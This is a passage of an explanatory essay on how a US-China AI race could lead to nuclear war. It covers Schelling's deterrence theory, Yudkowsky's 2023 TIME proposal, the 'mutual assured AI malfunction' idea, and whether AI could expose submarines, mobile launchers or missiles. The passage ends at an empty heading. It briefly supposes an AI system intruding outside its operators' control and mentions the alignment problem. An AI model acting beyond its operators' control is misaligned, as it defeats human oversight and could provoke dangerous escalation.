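# Nuclear War Risk in the AI Race: The Arguments for Speed, Caution and Verified Limits

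## Nuclear deterrence and the AI race: the ideas needed

The AI race is the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a growing number of researchers ask whether the competition could end in a nuclear exchange, in which two states use nuclear weapons against each other, from a few warheads to whole arsenals. Most of their arguments borrow from theory that strategists and political scientists developed during the Cold War, largely to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could arm against each other for four decades without fighting an all-out war.

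### Retaliation and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence works by threatening a response that a potential attacker expects would harm it more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, that threat depends on how the victim could still respond after being attacked. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with devastating nuclear force. A disarming first strike is an attempt to eliminate that capability by destroying the state's missiles, bombers and submarines before it can use them.

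In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) drew a distinction on which much of the later theory depends. Even when two states have enough weapons to obliterate each other, the balance is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Otherwise, whoever fires first might destroy the other's weapons and escape punishment. Schelling compared this to an Old West gunfight. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, but the one who shot first might survive, so each had a reason to draw first. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing early. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two rivals could still strike back after being attacked, known as a second-strike capability, so attacking first is suicidal for either.

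A missile that can hit cities but not the other side's forces gives its owner no reason to strike first, so Schelling counted it as a defensive weapon. He thought Americans should find missile submarines reassuring on both sides, since a country whose submarines cannot be found has no need to fire their missiles early. Larger arsenals can also make the balance more stable. Suppose that one attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and that the defender needs about 100 survivors to retaliate adequately. To reduce the defender to that number, the attacker must fire about 200 missiles if the defender has 200, about 800 if it has 400, and about 2,400 if it has 800. The ratio the attacker needs rises from one-to-one to three-to-one, so a small secret build-up becomes less useful. Schelling thought this calculation too simplified to make a strong case for arms races,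 but it does explain why analysts of deterrence care more about how many weapons would survive an attack than about how many a state owns.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States splits its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and that submarines are the hardest of these to find. They also argue that such an arsenal protects a state's own survival far better than it protects distant interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to make a nuclear threat believable, and nuclear powers have gone on fighting through proxies.

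Some scholars doubt that MAD explains the long peace. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), doubt that nuclear weapons changed international politics as deeply as the theory implies. Some sceptics also doubt that retaliation was ever as secure as it looked.

### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first when war seems possible. It can fail even between two parties who want peace. In Schelling's illustration, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and that fear gives him a reason to shoot first.

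Schelling put numbers to the problem. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −*h*. Since *h* is less than 1, both sides prefer peace even to a successful attack. Now add a probability *P*, known to both, that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. Holding fire is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding fire is the better choice only as long as

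*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, as in Schelling's own example, each side will hold off as long as the chance that the other will attack for no good reason is no more than 50 per cent. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough to make the worried side attack. Its rival can foresee this and attacks too. In this version of the model, mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk below the threshold and makes war certain above it.

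Real leaders know neither *P* nor *h*, so nobody can calculate the risk of war from the formula, but it does show where the pressure to strike comes from. Anything that raises the gain from striking first, such as more accurate missiles or bombers parked in the open, leaves less room for error, even if nobody's intentions have changed. By the same logic, Schelling could recommend that a state help pay for its enemy's warning system, because an enemy that feels safe from surprise attack has less reason to strike on a false alarm.

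### The threat that leaves something to chance

Under MAD, starting a nuclear war is suicide, so a rival has little reason to believe a state that threatens to start one. Schelling's answer was that a state can threaten a *risk* of war when it cannot credibly threaten war itself. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. But if he starts rocking the boat, the companion may well pick up the oars. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and competing in this way is called brinkmanship.

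A small risk can be enough. If the target would gain 1 from defiance and lose *X* in a disaster, defiance is a losing bet whenever the probability of disaster is above 1/(1 + *X*). If the loss is 99 times the gain, the break-even probability is 1 per cent. The risk can also arise without anyone intending it. In a crisis both sides put forces on alert, which raises the chance that a false alarm or a panicking officer will start a war that neither government chose.

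The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba by sea to make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) recounts how the two governments began to lose control of events. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems gave several false alarms. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing to bear the danger than President John F. Kennedy, and backed down.

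This account has a gap, because even after an accident, a leader has to order a retaliatory strike unless a machine fires automatically. Robert Powell, a theorist of nuclear strategy, concluded that if leaders are rational and keep control of escalation, nothing remains to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that control and chance can coexist, because the person in control may be angry, humiliated or wrong about what the adversary is doing. No leader can be sure how another will react under that strain, and this uncertainty is enough to frighten both. Their version fits the Cuban missile crisis better, since Kennedy and Khrushchev kept making choices throughout.

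We cannot infer from the peaceful outcome that the danger was small. Schelling compared that inference to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe.

### The security dilemma, prevention and pre-emption

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why rivals build weapons even when neither wants a war. No world government protects states from one another, so each must protect itself. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to do this make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon, because a superior German fleet would have exposed Britain to invasion.

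Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence. If defence is easier, a state can make itself safe without frightening its neighbours much, and arms races tend to settle down. Waiting for clear evidence of a rival's intentions is too dangerous when attack is easier. States also have a fear that no weapon can remove, which is that a government that is content today may have a different leader or different aims in ten years.

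Such fears can lead to two kinds of first attack. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, because its government expected Iraq to build a nuclear weapon, though Iraq did not yet have one. Jervis quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death".

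A pre-emptive attack is one launched because the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike. The pressure to pre-empt was strong in the summer of 1914, when the European powers believed that whichever army moved first could advance far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Jervis observes that the navies felt no such pressure. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications ruled out a quick victory at sea, so each fleet prepared to defend itself.

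A state considering a preventive attack watches a trend over months or years and can, in principle, negotiate about it, while a state considering pre-emption may have only days to decide, or minutes in the missile age. Good second-strike forces remove most of the reason to pre-empt. They also make a preventive attack on a nuclear power very dangerous, though a state that expected to lose its own second-strike capability soon might be more willing to accept that danger.

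### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary in strictness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

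People also disagree about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The expected wait has shortened quickly in recent years. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

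Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The cycle could include hardware if AI helped to design chips and build them at scale. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this cycle.

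People disagree about whether the cycle would accelerate out of control and how quickly its results would matter outside the laboratory. Sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, similarly cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

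A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This is the most contested of the terms because it combines forecasts about technology and war. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to eliminate any lead before its holder could use it. Between nuclear powers, much of the disagreement is about second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, the danger is grave no matter who wins.

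In the strict sense, an AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up AI development mainly to beat the other. A government that builds AI quickly for economic growth is not racing in this sense, although racing and building for growth can look alike from abroad. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which fits this definition of racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

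Each side also has trouble judging the other's progress. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still needed convincing. The Modern War Institute essay points out that there is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect superintelligence. A state could believe it is behind when it is ahead, or miss a rival's breakthrough.

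### Four routes from an AI race to a nuclear exchange

Writers on the subject describe four main ways in which the competition could lead to nuclear use. They can combine.

1. A state may fear that a rival's AI will soon deprive it of the ability to retaliate, and may use its nuclear weapons, or put them on a hair trigger, while it still can.
2. A state may launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme, for instance on its data centres, and the conflict that follows may escalate.
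3. Faster or automated decisions in a crisis may leave leaders too little time to catch a mistake, including the mistake of reading an AI incident, such as an intrusion by a system outside its operators' control, as an enemy attack.
4. The race may make a conventional war between nuclear powers likelier, for instance over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that war may turn nuclear.

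## How nuclear war entered arguments about the AI race

In all four routes, a nuclear exchange is a possible consequence of an AI race. People also use nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI, as a US advisory commission did in 2024 when it called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some use nuclear war as a measure of how much risk is worth taking to stop dangerous AI, as the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2023.

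The three uses need different evidence. A race to build AI could start a war even if AI turned out to be nothing like an atomic bomb. Someone who thinks such a war unlikely may still have to decide how much risk of it to accept.

### Early work on AI and nuclear stability

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gave an early account of the possible consequences. Geist and Lohn's employer, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had held three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. Nuclear security specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might change the nuclear balance by 2040. They appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely damage stability between nuclear powers, but not on how it would do so.

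Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into camps. "Complacents" thought AI good enough to upset the nuclear balance was too hard to build. "Alarmists" thought it could be built and should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" were more interested in what an enemy could do to such a system, for example by hacking it or feeding it false data, which might make matters better or worse.

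Geist and Lohn treat perception as at least as important as performance. A system that could find every enemy missile launcher would be extremely hard to build, and there are technical reasons to think that even advanced AI would fail at it. But a system can alarm a rival just by looking capable. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does, presumably because the rival still has time to act.

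Geist and Lohn pointed to Russia as already reacting to such fears. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge thermonuclear warhead to the American coast. They saw the drone as a response to America's missile defences and its skill at targeting nuclear forces. Because communicating underwater is difficult, the drone would have to steer itself, which recent progress in AI had made possible. They worried that other insecure states would also turn to unfamiliar weapons, and that the resulting balance would be less stable than the Cold War balance.

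Geist and Lohn wrote little about superintelligence because they thought it had limited relevance to the future of nuclear warfare. It would make the world unrecognisable, they thought, and "either save or destroy humanity in the process". They concentrated on AI that improves a great deal but remains fallible. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, continued this work with chapters on reducing the risks and on using machine learning to verify nuclear arms control.

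In September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that the country that leads in AI will eventually rule the world. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that he might be the only leader to have said this so bluntly, but that other powers seemed to be thinking along similar lines.

### Nuclear war as a yardstick: the 2023 article in TIME

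In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He set out what he wanted instead in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which the magazine TIME ran on 29 March.

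1. If anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies, including the people of the country that built it.
2. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run will cross the line, so large training runs must stop everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
3. The ban fails if a country outside it builds a large computing cluster anyway. The countries inside must therefore be willing to destroy that cluster by airstrike.
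4. The country outside may have nuclear weapons and may threaten to retaliate.
5. Members should therefore rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should say openly that they will run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to enforce the ban.

Yudkowsky did not put numbers on this trade, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that a strike would lower the chance of human extinction by *p* and raise the chance of a nuclear exchange by *q*, and that extinction would be *k* times as bad as the exchange. Judged by expected losses, the strike is worth making only if

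*q* < *kp*.

If extinction is ten times as bad as nuclear war and the strike makes extinction one percentage point less likely, the break-even risk of nuclear war is 10 per cent. If the strike makes extinction only a tenth of a percentage point less likely, the break-even risk is 1 per cent.

The important number is *p*, the part of the danger from AI that the strike removes. It is easy to overestimate, and may be much smaller than the whole danger. A country that loses one cluster may build another, or hide the next one better. So a reader could fully accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. But the threat alone might stop the country from building the cluster, which would give the members the benefit without a strike.

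Much of the reaction concerned whether Yudkowsky had called for nuclear attacks. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop, but he had not written that. In a note of 31 March he explained that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, carried out even if the other country threatened a nuclear response. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

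VICE's better objection, which still holds after the correction, was that an American airstrike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one on a data centre in Texas, would start a war between nuclear powers whatever weapons the attacker used. VICE also called it absurd to expect a nuclear superpower to give up AI at another's request, and pointed out that nuclear weapons exist now while superintelligence is hypothetical.

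Yudkowsky wanted to reduce the danger of war by stating clearly in advance what would trigger the use of force. He thought that vagueness about this had started both world wars. In his example, the United States, Britain and China believe that a large Russian cluster could kill everyone, and Russia promises to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. He argued that the allies must not let Russia think they would back down. This clarity helps if Russia is bluffing or undecided. It does not prevent war if Russia means its promise and builds the cluster anyway, because both sides have then committed themselves to fighting. Yudkowsky accepted this because he thought the allies would rationally prefer even certain retaliation to allowing the cluster.

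Yudkowsky cited Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent. It is a precedent for attacking a country that has signed no agreement with the attacker, but not for risking nuclear retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, called his own proposal extraordinary, and did not expect governments to adopt it.

Readers argued over the same points under Yudkowsky's article on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One compared the proposal to treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, saying that these make fighting less likely because everyone knows how they will be enforced. Another replied that bombing a country that never joined is not treaty enforcement. A third said that nobody had ever seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange over a breach of a nuclear arms treaty. Some thought the answer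 depended on probabilities. If the risk from AI was about 1 per cent, one reader wrote, most people would agree that the proposals were deranged. Someone else answered that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, not counting the children who would never be born.

Later in 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a statement that made a milder comparison. Rendall and colleagues report that it called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories mentioned nuclear war to convey how serious the danger was, without proposing to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

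Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reason that way about AI might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of it, and so risk extinction, rather than fall behind. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would risk war to stop an AI project that he thinks would kill everyone.

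### From the Manhattan Project to deterrence

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report, with 32 recommendations to Congress. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reference to the American wartime project that built the first atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This standard is more demanding than many definitions of AGI and closer to superintelligence.

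The Commission judged the two countries to be "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The title is overstated, because the Commission only advises Congress. But an official body had now recommended racing, and had used the project that built the atomic bomb as its example.

The Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, and mutual assured destruction (MAD) followed. The article introduced a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called *Superintelligence Strategy*, and appeared in 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its R1 model. It applies the logic of MAD to AI. In its account, if the United States or China came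 close to superintelligence, the other would see a national emergency and might threaten sabotage to prevent a monopoly. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the prospect of such sabotage deters each state from trying for dominance. The article also proposes treating advanced chips more like uranium, with close records of where they go.

The same analogy supported two different policies within a few months. The Commission compared the AI race to the situation in 1942, when the aim was to get the bomb first, but by 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors were comparing it to the period after 1949, when neither side could hope to keep the bomb for itself. Their comparison also brought superintelligence, which Geist and Lohn had left aside, into the discussion of deterrence.

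### What leaders said in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* collected the political responses.

President Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September, said only China was happy about it, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said rushing regulations into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. Senator Ted Cruz had said the previous week that if there had to be killer robots, he preferred American ones to Chinese.

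Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance.

None of these four statements, as CBS News quotes them, mentions nuclear war. Trump and Johnson talked about winning and losing. Cruz came closest to discussing war, but he was talking about who would own the robots, not what might happen if two nuclear powers both had them. The Chinese ministry rejected talk of a threat without naming a specific danger. They all spoke before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September.

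Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* opens with a scenario from Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, in which AI gains control of nuclear weapons and sets off a conflict between nuclear powers. Gulf News judges this highly unlikely while humans keep control over launches. It later calls the AI race "the new nuclear arms race", but this is an analogy, whereas Musk's scenario is a claim about consequences. His scenario could happen without a race if a single careless government gave AI control of its arsenal. A race could also lead to war while humans kept control of every launch.

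Politicians who talk only about winning the AI race may have considered the risk of war and decided that it is small, but their public statements don't show it. A leader who counts only the benefits of winning will find almost any increase in speed worthwhile, so leaving out the risk of war affects policy as well as rhetoric.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, thinks the comparison has some value. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that nuclear weapons combined a scientific breakthrough with a new danger to humanity and forced strategists to rethink their basic assumptions, as superintelligence would if it arrived. Nuclear deterrence theory is also the richest body of thought on how rivals can live with mutual vulnerability, so people who worry about AI and stability would be foolish to ignore it.

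But AI differs from nuclear weapons in large ways. A nuclear warhead is a weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and the 2025 TIME article itself describes it as touching nearly every field from medicine to finance. Governments could confine much of the bomb's development to secret state laboratories, but private companies lead in AI, and some, including DeepSeek, publish their models for others to build on. Rehman notes that a government may not know about an important military advance made by one of its own companies. A ban on advanced AI would also take away tools that hospitals and businesses might want, whereas a ban on building bombs takes little away from ordinary people.

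AI is also harder to count than the missiles and bombers on which American and Soviet negotiators could base limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. The lack of a visible test for superintelligence adds to the uncertainty and weakens any comparison with MAD, under which each side knows what an attack would bring. Nuclear war could become more likely if neither side can measure the other's AI, because both could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning.

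Chips are a partial exception to the counting problem. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops appeared to agree that the laws and norms against nuclear proliferation could not be copied for military AI, because the technologies were too different. Some AI researchers among them thought that control might still be possible through hardware, because only a few factories made components such as graphics processors, but many others doubted it. At the last workshop, most participants were sceptical of arms control for AI in general, and some feared that it would need measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. The proposal to track chips like uranium revives the hardware idea, but a count of chips does not show how capable the resulting AI is.

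The last difference is that a bomb has no aims of its own, so nuclear security is mostly about controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command. Developers of advanced AI must also control the system itself, which might outwit them. The difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem. Unlike the winner of a race to the atomic bomb, a state that won a race to superintelligence might not control what it had built, and the Manhattan Project offers little guidance about that.

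### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

People who argue for a race assume that there is an opponent. China wants strong AI companies and is getting them. Gulf News reports that the gap with the United States has narrowed rapidly as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others release increasingly competitive models. American agencies, including the FBI, have accused Chinese firms of theft on an "industrial scale", partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing rejects the accusation and has also refused to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that the Chinese government regards the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

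All this is evidence that China is competing, but the claim that it is racing to superintelligence also requires evidence of its aims, and there is little of it. In a footnote, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

There is more evidence against the idea that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest such a goal. Xi has called for open-source development and a global pact on AI governance, and in June 2026 he warned of losing control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the race, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence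 and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed.

The United States has not always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

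Public statements are weak evidence about a programme that a government would have good reason to hide, and calls for open-source cooperation serve the interests of a country that is behind. It seems safe to conclude only that there is good evidence that China is trying to catch up in AI, and little public evidence that it is racing to superintelligence.

That could change, partly because of what Americans say. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. This is the security dilemma again, with rhetoric instead of an arms buildup as the trigger. When Chinese officials hear the American president say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they have to consider what losing would mean for China.

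## Whether advanced AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate

The consequences for China of losing the AI race depend largely on whether its nuclear forces would still deter an attack. Some writers fear that they might not.

1. Advanced AI lets a state find and destroy a rival's submarines and missile launchers, intercept the missiles that survive, or disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders detect attacks and order launches.
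2. The state's leaders become confident enough in this ability to use it, or to threaten to.
3. The rival cannot adapt in time.
4. The rival can no longer deter an attack, so it must give way to the leading state's demands.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "strategic monopoly" to describe the position of a state that has removed its rivals' ability to retaliate. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which new drones or cyberweapons let a state overpower its rivals while their nuclear deterrents survive. They mention three technologies as possibilities, not forecasts: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile shield.

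*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in more detail how advanced AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate. James Fearon argues that it probably won't, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, went through the technologies one by one in a November 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They mostly agreed with Fearon but were more worried about what happens if AI improves very fast.

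### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous and seawater blocks radar. Searchers therefore depend mainly on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and a modern submarine is quiet compared with the ocean around it. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help most in finding submarines by combining weak clues. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake on the surface that satellite radar might pick up. Software that compared readings from thousands of sensors might detect a pattern that human analysts would miss. Pimpale would add satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea. He writes that lasers at certain frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, though only in clear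 weather. Because satellites would give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

The drones look like the weakest part of this plan. According to Winter-Levy, most of them have little endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances, and it would take an enormous number of them to make even part of the ocean transparent. Some sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces can protect them. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the nuclear powers could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

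Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that this tracking never came close to allowing a disarming first strike. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine has probably failed. But the episode shows that a nuclear power can be slow to fix a serious weakness.

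### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. AI has a clearer use in finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* describes an early Pentagon project to use AI for this search. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said a machine could learn to look for a transporter 15 metres long and 4.7 metres wide.

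Imaging satellites have also become much cheaper, and their images more detailed. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993, which cost $200 million to build and could show details about 10 metres across, with today's SkySats, which cost less than $5 million and can show details of half a metre. The 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and their operator plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day.

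That would cut the average gap between photographs from four hours to 48 minutes. If a launcher can drive in any direction, the area in which it could be hiding grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so a gap one-fifth as long makes the area one twenty-fifth as large. Roads and terrain complicate this, but the size of the area matters a great deal because in most unclassified models, Winter-Levy explains, the attacker bombards the whole area with a limited supply of nuclear warheads.

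Researchers disagree about how vulnerable mobile missile launchers are. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that accurate weapons and better remote sensing had already made hardening and concealment, the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear forces, less effective. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also found a growing ability to attack other states' deterrents, even mobile ones. But *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, concluded that space-based radar was unlikely to put mobile missiles at serious risk, because states could defeat its tracking with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. That finding covers only radar, so combining radar with cameras, intercepted signals and AI analysis might still work better.

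Many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy trucks. If a state has three convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has four times as many targets. In a war the state could also attack the satellites, though that would be far more provocative than using nets.

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker already knows where they are, but it has to hit them almost directly and before their missiles launch. Pimpale expects missiles to become precise enough to destroy silos using low-yield warheads that produce little fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and worries that leaders would find such a strike easier to contemplate. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave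 the victim very little time to launch its own missiles before they were hit.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every launcher. But the defences would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. AI could help to predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that the software would need good data about the rival's decoys. The rival has a strong incentive to hide that data, and could manipulate its missile tests so that observers train their software on misleading examples.

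Cost has been an equally serious obstacle to missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1, so the defender runs out of money first. He thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering and administration. He suggests that by the mid-2030s, the cost of developing and making military hardware could fall tenfold for the country with the AI lead. That country might then be able to afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned after the 1980s because of the expense.

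Judging by Pimpale's own figures, this would be difficult. A tenfold cut would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. His example of a reversed ratio uses a $100,000 interceptor, which requires a hundredfold cut. His evidence about spending comes from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the total. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and any further cut would have to come from manufacturing, materials and components. Pimpale does expect components to become cheaper. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to measure their orientation. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

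For now, missile defense offers poor value even against a small arsenal. Winter-Levy cites discussion of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, an underwater drone once called Status-6. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, given how much contraband already gets through. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

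### Disabling command and communications

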